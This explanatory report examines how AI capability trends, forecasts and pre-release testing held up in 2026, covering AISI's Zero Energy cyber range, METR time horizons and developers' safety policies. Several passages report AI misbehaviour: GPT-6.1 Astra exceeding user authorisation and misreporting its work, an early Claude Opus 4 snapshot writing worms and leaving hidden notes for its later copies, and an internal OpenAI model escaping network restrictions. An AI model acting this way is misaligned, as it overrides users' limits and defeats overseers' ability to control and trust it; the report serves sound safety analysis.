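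Anthropic used another small survey for Mythos Preview. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with 0.1% to 27% of staff holding the first view. METR's objection is serious, but it concerns how much a developer can conclude from its evidence, and METR did not show that the model was more capable than Anthropic expected.

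Developers could test the claim with little effort by forecasting results before outside tests begin. A company would give a third party the score it expects on the evaluator's test, with a 90% interval. AISI's private ranges would suit this well because the company couldn't run the test first. If the company's forecasts are well calibrated, about one result in 20 should land above the interval. Four or more out of 20 would be good evidence that outsiders find more than developers expect, since that would happen less than 2% of the time if the forecasts were well calibrated.

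## Trend lines and forecasts that were overtaken

AISI, an outside tester, expected its newest cyber range to last into 2027, but two OpenAI models had completed it by the end of November 2026. Forecasts of AI ability usually start from a trend line through past results. These lines depend heavily on a few models, a few long tasks, and the date the forecaster gives each model.

### How AISI fits its cyber trend

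AISI's cyber time horizons come from its set of shorter, self-contained tasks, with the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. To get a trend, it takes the 80% horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time and fits an exponential curve to them:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time. This curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

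In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Doubling every 4.7 months means 5.9-fold growth in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at 8 months. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster line. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend, and it described its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

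The measurements are weak at the upper end because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on all six, so AISI had almost no failures from which to judge the limit of the model's ability. AISI also had few human timings for these tasks, and a larger sample of long tasks could have raised or lowered the estimates.

AISI checked whether any single model was responsible for the February trend by leaving out each one in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold a year. This suggests the trend doesn't depend much on any one model, but the check can't reveal a problem with the tasks, because every model was tested on the same ones.

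Software tasks show a similar pattern. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Many people considered that model a historic jump, but including it changed the doubling time by only about 5%. One unusual result has little effect on a trend line fitted over a year and a half, so the line is also slow to reflect a real change of pace.

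### METR runs out of long tasks

METR's tasks are longer than AISI's, but METR ran into the same problem. Its estimate for the early version of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, which is almost a year of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days).

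METR had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so it gave no precise estimates above that length. It thought its tasks could still identify a model much more capable than the best publicly known ones, but considered measurements in this range too unstable for exact comparisons or extrapolation.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the line. The larger task set that raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 in January 2026 also lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%. A lower start and a higher end make a steeper line, so progress since 2023 looked faster although most of the models were the same. The starting year made a larger difference still:

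| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new trend from 2019 uses the old estimates for the three earliest models. Figures in the same column can support a doubling time of either three months or six and a half, depending on the starting point. A later starting point could also explain part of AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7.

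METR has become more cautious over the year. The enlarged task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In a March review of its method, METR found that most reasonable changes to the statistical model lower recent 50% time horizons and many raise 80% horizons, so the choice of success rate affects how fast progress looks. METR did not trust any of the time-horizon figures it got from testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

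METR is working on longer tasks, but its time-horizon series may not continue in its present form. One contributor to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a discussion of these limits, expected that many replacement measures wouldn't use human hours at all. With such measures, METR might be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon is over 200 hours. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two measures to their forecasting model, companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. They did so partly because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated programming, according to their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

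### The bend in Anthropic's line

Anthropic looked for a change of pace in a different measure, its own version of the ECI. It fitted one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen release, the breakpoint, and a second line from there on, then divided the second slope by the first. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the results for two breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
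|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The two "before" slopes are nearly identical, so almost all the uncertainty is in the "after" slopes. With the later breakpoint, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which was announced only 61 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Any unusual result over such a short period produces a steep line.

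The size of the jump is uncertain as well. Anthropic's chart, read by eye, shows Mythos Preview at about 161 and Opus 4.6 at about 153, a gain of 8 points, or about six months of progress at the old pace. The fitted slope implies a gain of about 11 points, or 8.6 months. Anthropic later reported an interval for Mythos 5 from 3 points below the estimate to 6 above it. If Mythos Preview's score was that uncertain, a gain of 8 points could have been anywhere from 5 to 14, even before allowing for error in Opus 4.6's score.

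The next model, Opus 4.7, gave little support to the idea of a new trend. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and it fit the old trend line. This may be because Mythos Preview was a larger and more expensive type of model, in which case the two should be plotted on separate lines. Anthropic didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

People used the jump to predict METR's result before METR published it, and their predictions differed widely. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared 19 models' general ability scores with their METR horizons and predicted 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, added 8.6 months of progress at one doubling every three months, and got 87 hours. In a discussion of *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one reader calculated a doubling time of 24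 days from another reader's estimate of a 5.7-fold jump.

METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" fits Donahue's forecast best, and 87 hours is outside METR's interval. But METR tested an early version, and its interval is wide enough to allow very different rates of progress. Going from 12 hours to 16 in 61 days means doubling every 147 days, slightly slower than METR's usual trend. At the top of the interval, 55 hours, the doubling time would be 28 days. At the bottom, 8.5 hours, there would have been no progress.

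### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design.

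Most cyber tests contain a weakness planted for the model to find, but AISI planted no route into Zero Energy. The NCSC's review didn't find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil*. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated security software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts with a computer on the network but no login details. To succeed, it must recover the password hash of the research section's main administrator. An attacker can often use this scrambled form of the password in place of the password itself.

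AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
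|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, luck would put all three failures with Sol just once in 455 deals of the cards. But these are successor models, not checkpoints of one model, so the results can't show how much a model improves during its last weeks of training. (AISI did test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, but published no second version to compare it with.)

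The size of the gain is much harder to measure. Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy between two of the models tested, so AISI got no partial success rates. Both Astra models have perfect records, so they now differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 60% less per success, although that depends on OpenAI's prices as well as the model's skill.

Other tests show a smaller difference between the same two generations. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum score on these tests, which would hide a large gain. Success at evading detection had plenty of room to rise but only went from 51% to 52%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully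 hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, because testers don't share a single definition of "hardened", and Zero Energy had no security team to evade.

#### An easier start than AISI intended

AISI's forecast was about a harder test than the one the models completed. An error in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise". The Astra models still had no login details, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it presumably had the same advantage. Nobody knows whether the Astra models would have completed the intended version.

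The range was also easier to attack than many real targets. It had no staff watching for or responding to attacks. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September onwards. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations now use cloud services. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the products available to the public.

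AISI thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

The forecast was wrong, but less clearly than the headlines suggest. Still, AISI said that models compromised the range much sooner than it had expected. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI's other forecasts were also too low, even though it kept raising them through 2026. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. Zero Energy couldn't have provided such evidence, because a model slightly better than GPT-6.2 Astra and one far better would both get a perfect score.

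### How forecasts have scored

News stories are a poor guide to how often forecasters underestimate AI, because an overtaken forecast makes a better story than an accurate one. Forecasts with a number and a deadline are more useful. Two good sources are the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises panels and tournaments, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The mathematics forecast below is the median expert's, from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

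| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (programming) by mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% | Too fast |
| The same, by the end of 2025 | 88% (a forecasting survey) | 81% | Too fast |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% (median expert) | Happened in November 2026 | Probably too slow |
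| METR's 50% horizon for Mythos Preview | 16 hours (Donahue) | At least 16 hours | Consistent |
| A model released in 2026 completes Zero Energy | No (AISI) | Yes, from an easier start | Too slow |

The programming forecasts were much too high in the short run. *AI 2027* predicted a 13-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 72% to 85%, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% the following April, so the forecast was less than a year early. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% using more data. In the original grading, averaging individual predictions instead of categories also gave 75%.

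The forecasters found that METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on which curve is used to grade it.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a prize of a million dollars. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts about them in August and September 2025. The publication Understanding AI reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

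Taken alone, the 60% forecast did reasonably well. Its Brier score, which squares the distance between a forecast and what happened, is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would score 0.25. But the timing was surprising. If the median expert had thought the chance was the same every year until the end of 2040, a 60% total would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026. Most experts probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the early figure even lower.

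Large tournaments are better evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than one correct or mistaken answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions they had answered in 2022, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI benchmark progress was faster than expected. It also found that accuracy on these short-term questions was only limited evidence of whose long-term views to trust.

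Forecasters have erred in both directions. The forecasts here that were too fast come mainly from people who expected unusually rapid progress, and the clearest examples of those that were too slow come from broader groups and from AISI. A forecaster who responded to the Zero Energy surprise by speeding up every forecast would have done worse on SWE-bench in 2025.

### How the date changes the trend

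On AISI's February trend, dating Mythos Preview by its announcement instead of its first internal use, 42 days earlier, makes a difference of a factor of 1.23. Dating it by AISI's second report, 78 days after first use, makes a larger one. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, the trend line rises in that time by a factor of

2^(78/143) = 1.46

The date matters more when the trend is faster. A quantity that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of only 1.25 in 78 days.

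If every model is dated 42 days late, the whole trend line moves to the right but keeps its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change. A growing delay makes the slope shallower. Suppose that true horizons double every 4.7 months for 18 months, while the delay grows from nothing to 78 days. The same number of doublings is then spread over 626 days instead of 548, and the measured doubling time becomes 5.4 months. If companies start to hold strong models back for longer, progress will look slower on a chart of release dates than it does inside the companies.

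Mixing kinds of date is worse, especially over short periods. Take the 8-point gain between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and date Opus 4.6 by its release on 5 February:

| Date used for Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6 | Points per year | Ratio to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 19 | 154 | 9.8 |
| Announcement | 61 | 48 | 3.0 |
| AISI's second report | 97 | 30 | 1.9 |

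Only the middle row treats both models the same way. Anthropic's staff presumably used Opus 4.6 before its release too, so the first row includes the period of internal use for one model but not for the other. The middle row still depends on when Anthropic chose to make its announcement. If it had waited another two months, the apparent speed-up would have been half as large for the same model.

### What a forecaster should record

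For each result, a forecaster should write down which version the tester used and every date that is known, and then use the same kind of date for every model on the chart. Release dates suit a forecast of what customers or attackers will be able to use. The first internal date is better for judging how fast developers are advancing, but outsiders often don't know it. For METR's estimate of Mythos Preview, the record might look like this:

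| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Early; not necessarily the one partners received |
| First internal use of any version | 24 February 2026 |
| Test | March 2026 |
| Announcement | 7 April 2026 |
| Publication | 8 May 2026 |
| Tasks | 228, of which 5 take at least 16 hours |
| Result | At least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

The token budget, the scaffold and the version of the task set are also worth reporting with each result, since a change in any of them can look like progress. Results near the top of a test are worth marking as lower bounds, because fitting a curve through "at least 16 hours" as if it were exactly 16 would make the trend too flat.

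A forecast needs a probability. AISI wrongly expected Zero Energy to last the year, but a forecaster who gave it a 55% chance of lasting would have made a much smaller mistake than one who gave it 99%. A forecast also needs a rule for how to score it if the test changes or the tester stops publishing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a June round in which panelists forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizons. Those forecasts will be hard to score if METR gives no precise figures above 16 hours.

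Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. He bases this on their usual lag, which Help Net Security quotes him as putting at four to six months. His prediction could be scored if it included a probability and specified a test, a token budget and a required number of successes. It would also need to specify which version of Zero Energy counts, because AISI plans to fix the router and test models from both outside and inside the network.

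## How developers decide on release while the model is still changing

A developer that mislabels a checkpoint may release a model it hasn't properly tested. The most thorough tests take weeks, so developers test a few checkpoints closely and argue that the results also hold for the one they release.

### When companies test again

Leading developers have published policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the policies also cover when to test and how the results affect decisions about training and release. Under the early policies, companies decided when to test by counting months and measuring "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). Under the later ones, they rely more on judging how much a model's ability has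 grown.

| Company | Earlier trigger for testing | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months (2023); a fourfold increase or six months' worth of post-training improvements (2024) | An updated risk assessment for any release "significantly more capable" than the models already assessed (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every twofold increase (2023 draft) | Tests before each frontier release, and again if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain (2025) |
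| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular tests of the strongest models, and a new assessment if a later version has meaningful new abilities (2025) |

Time and compute are easy to track, but ability doesn't closely follow either. If a three-month timer had started when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it would have had four weeks left when the company announced Mythos Preview. By then, the ability of Anthropic's best model had risen by an amount that would have taken about six months at the earlier pace.

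The newer rules sensibly base testing requirements on a model's capability, but a company has to test the model to measure that capability. Anthropic handles this by running quick automated tests on many snapshots and slow tests on very few.

Which checkpoints OpenAI tests depends on how dangerous the model is. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, so the release version matters most. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI has to test unfinished checkpoints too. Google DeepMind's approach comes closest of the three to a formal safety margin. It sets an alert level below each threshold, so that a model should trigger a warning before it can cross the threshold between two rounds of testing.

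OpenAI still uses compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy it added in May 2026, because the law uses them.

All these rules leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the phrase "significantly more capable" leaves it similar discretion. OpenAI's leaders can reject the safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends.

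### Claude Mythos Preview: more caution than the policy required

The first decision Anthropic made about Mythos Preview was whether staff could use it widely. This came well before there was a release candidate. Anthropic based the decision on a 24-hour review, which was long enough for automated checks but much shorter than outside testers need for their best-known tests.

The review missed some problems in Anthropic's safety processes, which the company found only after staff had started using the model. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) mentions errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic didn't think they posed significant risks with this model, but it admitted that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

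Anthropic reports the best score that any snapshot of a model gets on automated weapons tests. This tends to overstate the model's ability, which is a sensible way to err when judging whether a model is dangerous.

The human trials on an earlier snapshot are harder to judge because Anthropic chose the snapshot using automated scores and its staff's knowledge of how the snapshots differed, but the trials measured things that the automated tests mostly didn't. Experts found that the model was very good at combining published research but over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. In a separate trial on planning a catastrophic attack, no participant using the model produced a plan without critical flaws.

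Anthropic relied heavily on these weaknesses to argue that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons. If the model's scientific judgement had improved between the two snapshots, tests of knowledge and routine skills might not have shown it. Anthropic probably would have noticed a large change, since its staff used the model every day, but readers have to take the company's word that the snapshots were comparable.

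Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict the release to selected partners, according to a footnote in the system card. The thresholds in the card concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and Anthropic judged the risk from each to be low enough.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes an October message from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic deserves credit for being more careful than it had promised to be. But outsiders can't count on that happening again, because a different management could have followed the same policy and released the model to everyone.

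### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI handled a similar problem differently in August 2026. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra, perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking.

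It did reach that level, and OpenAI released it anyway on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use. So OpenAI's policy allows release even when a model crosses the highest threshold, but under different conditions.

The published test results changed after the release. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's health benchmark scores because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added new results for the same model.

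OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled the release on 28 September, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI didn't say which.

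These faults seem to have come with an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task got difficult. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle finishes more tasks, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask. A developer that looked only at capability scores could have considered GPT-6.1 Astra the better release candidate.

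The two decisions suggest that a release depends less on what the model can do than on whether the company thinks it can control the model. OpenAI could use filters to restrict GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. False reports about finished work are much harder to filter out, because the user often has no other account to compare them with.

### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Outside testers' advice, like their scores, can go out of date. In spring 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying that snapshot to customers or inside the company. In artificial test scenarios, the model had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

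Anthropic trained Opus 4 further before releasing it in May 2025, and published Apollo's advice in the system card. The company attributed much of the behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful standing instructions, which it traced partly to a set of training examples that staff had accidentally left out. Anthropic considered the problem largely fixed in the final model.

The company released different weights from the ones Apollo had warned about, so it didn't simply overrule its tester. But Apollo's published findings cover only the early snapshot, and the evidence that the problem was fixed came from the company itself. Apollo's tests probably made the released Opus 4 look worse behaved than it was, while AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview underestimated the released model's capabilities.

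Early tests still have a big advantage because the developer has time to act on the results. If Apollo had received only the final checkpoint a few days before launch, its results would have described the product better but been less useful to the people training it.

### Working out a safety margin

Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. Its testers measure 8 hours on a checkpoint from six weeks before the planned release. The released model's true horizon might be longer for three reasons.

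The model may have improved since the test. If AISI's February trend holds, six weeks of progress multiplies the horizon by 1.23. Better elicitation might also improve the results from the same weights, and the example uses a factor of 2 for this. That factor is fairly modest, since a larger token budget alone multiplied the strongest models' cyber horizons by 7.

The measurement also has sampling error, because the testers tried a limited number of tasks. METR estimated 16 hours for the early Mythos Preview, and the upper end of its interval was 55 hours, 3.4 times the estimate. The same ratio would be 5.5 for the interval that Lee cited for Claude Opus 4.6, so 3.4 isn't an extreme choice.

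| Step | Factor | Running total | Doublings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | – | 8 hours | – |
| Six weeks' drift | 1.23 | 9.8 hours | 0.3 |
| Better elicitation | 2 | 19.7 hours | 1.0 |
| Sampling error | 3.4 | 67 hours | 1.8 |

Multiplying all three gives 67 hours, well over the threshold. But this assumes that elicitation and sampling error are both at their worst together. If they are independent, a common method is to take their logarithms, square them, add them and take the square root:

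8 × 1.23 × exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3.4)²)) = 8 × 1.23 × 4.08 ≈ 40 hours

This puts the upper limit almost exactly at the threshold, so whether the company needs stronger safeguards depends on how it combines the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true horizon has about a 2.5% chance of exceeding 40 hours and a 0.4% chance of exceeding 67 hours.

The 40-hour figure is probably a little too low. Sampling error can make a result too high or too low, but an elicitation gap nearly always means that the model can do more than the test showed. A company could treat part of the factor of 2 as expected and the rest as uncertain. With a factor of 1.41 for the expected gap and another factor of 1.41 for uncertainty, the limit is about 50 hours.

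Drift contributes least to the multiplied limit. Repeating the test on the final checkpoint would lower the limit only from 67 hours to 54. Keeping the old checkpoint but using four times as many comparable tasks would shrink the sampling factor from 3.4 to about 1.8 and lower the limit to 36 hours. On these figures, a company that can afford only one of the two should write more long tasks.

But the drift factor covers only average progress, and a model can improve faster than that. On Epoch AI's index, the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were about three or four months of progress apart. A gap that size would mean a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.8 instead of 1.23, and a multiplied limit of 85 to 98 hours. The next gap could be larger, and a company can't tell from a trend line, so it has to run at least its quick tests on the final weights, even though the calculation makes retesting look hardly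 worthwhile.

The margin also has to last after release, because users keep finding better prompts and scaffolds even when the model's weights stay fixed. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may therefore need new safeguards for an unchanged model.

### What a margin costs and what it misses

Wide margins will hold back many harmless models. To keep the multiplied limit under 40 hours, the company would have to act once it measured 4.8 hours, which at the usual pace is more than 14 months before the measured horizon reaches 40. With the combined errors, it would act at 8 hours, about 11 months ahead. If a company held back every model for a year because of a threshold that few of them had crossed, it would lose customers to less careful rivals, and defenders would lose useful tools.

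Crossing a margin can lead to more testing or stronger filters, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, so this argument against margins is weaker than it would be if crossing one meant cancelling the release. Even a fairly small chance of crossing a threshold can justify a delay. If the chance is 2.5%, waiting is worthwhile when the possible harm is more than 40 times the harm from waiting, assuming the delay would prevent the possible harm. But companies seldom say how much risk they would accept, and all 12 in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on this, so outsiders can't tell whether a given margin is too wide or too narrow.

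Saturation is a more awkward problem, because applying a margin means multiplying a score. METR's estimate for the early Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which is a lower limit and can't be used to calculate an upper one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this undermines the policies, since companies justify releases partly by showing that the risk can't be above some level. It suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved, which would at least be hard to saturate.

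Without a usable score, companies fall back on judgement, and people can judge the same evidence differently. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April the company concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

METR's study from inside Anthropic, published in November, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. A reasonable person could disagree with her, because the estimate is right at the threshold and the interval extends well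 to either side.

A company can avoid some of these arguments by acting as though its model has crossed the threshold. For example, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help an amateur make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it applied the strong protections anyway. A company that does this then needs evidence that its safeguards work, which may be easier to get than proof that a very capable model can't do something. This approach works for misuse by customers, but it helps less if the danger is the model's own behaviour.

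Waiting until release is also too late to address some risks. Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview widely for research, model training and security before any customer had it. Anthropic is normally somewhat reassured that its earlier models showed no sign of pursuing dangerous goals, but it gave this less weight than usual because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6.

Mint reported that on 20 September an internal OpenAI research model, still in training and supposedly offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models. A safety margin on the release candidate would not have helped, because the model was still far from release.

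### Proposals to limit the pace

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing model development if safety work can't keep up. By the end of November, the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI had published proposals for doing so.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. As the main measure it suggests perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explains in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss, is

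L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the formula averages over N tokens. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which means it gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

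The measure has real advantages. A developer can calculate it before post-training begins, while there is still time to prepare, and it hasn't saturated since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that it is an excellent research tool. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published his own company's loss curve in reply. He doubted, however, that loss would work well as a limit, because it ignores everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

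| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints probably shared a pretrained base, and if so, loss couldn't have distinguished them. It also wouldn't have shown any of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics.

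Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want, so the limit might make some risks worse.

Other critics doubted that companies could compare their results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection. It also reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

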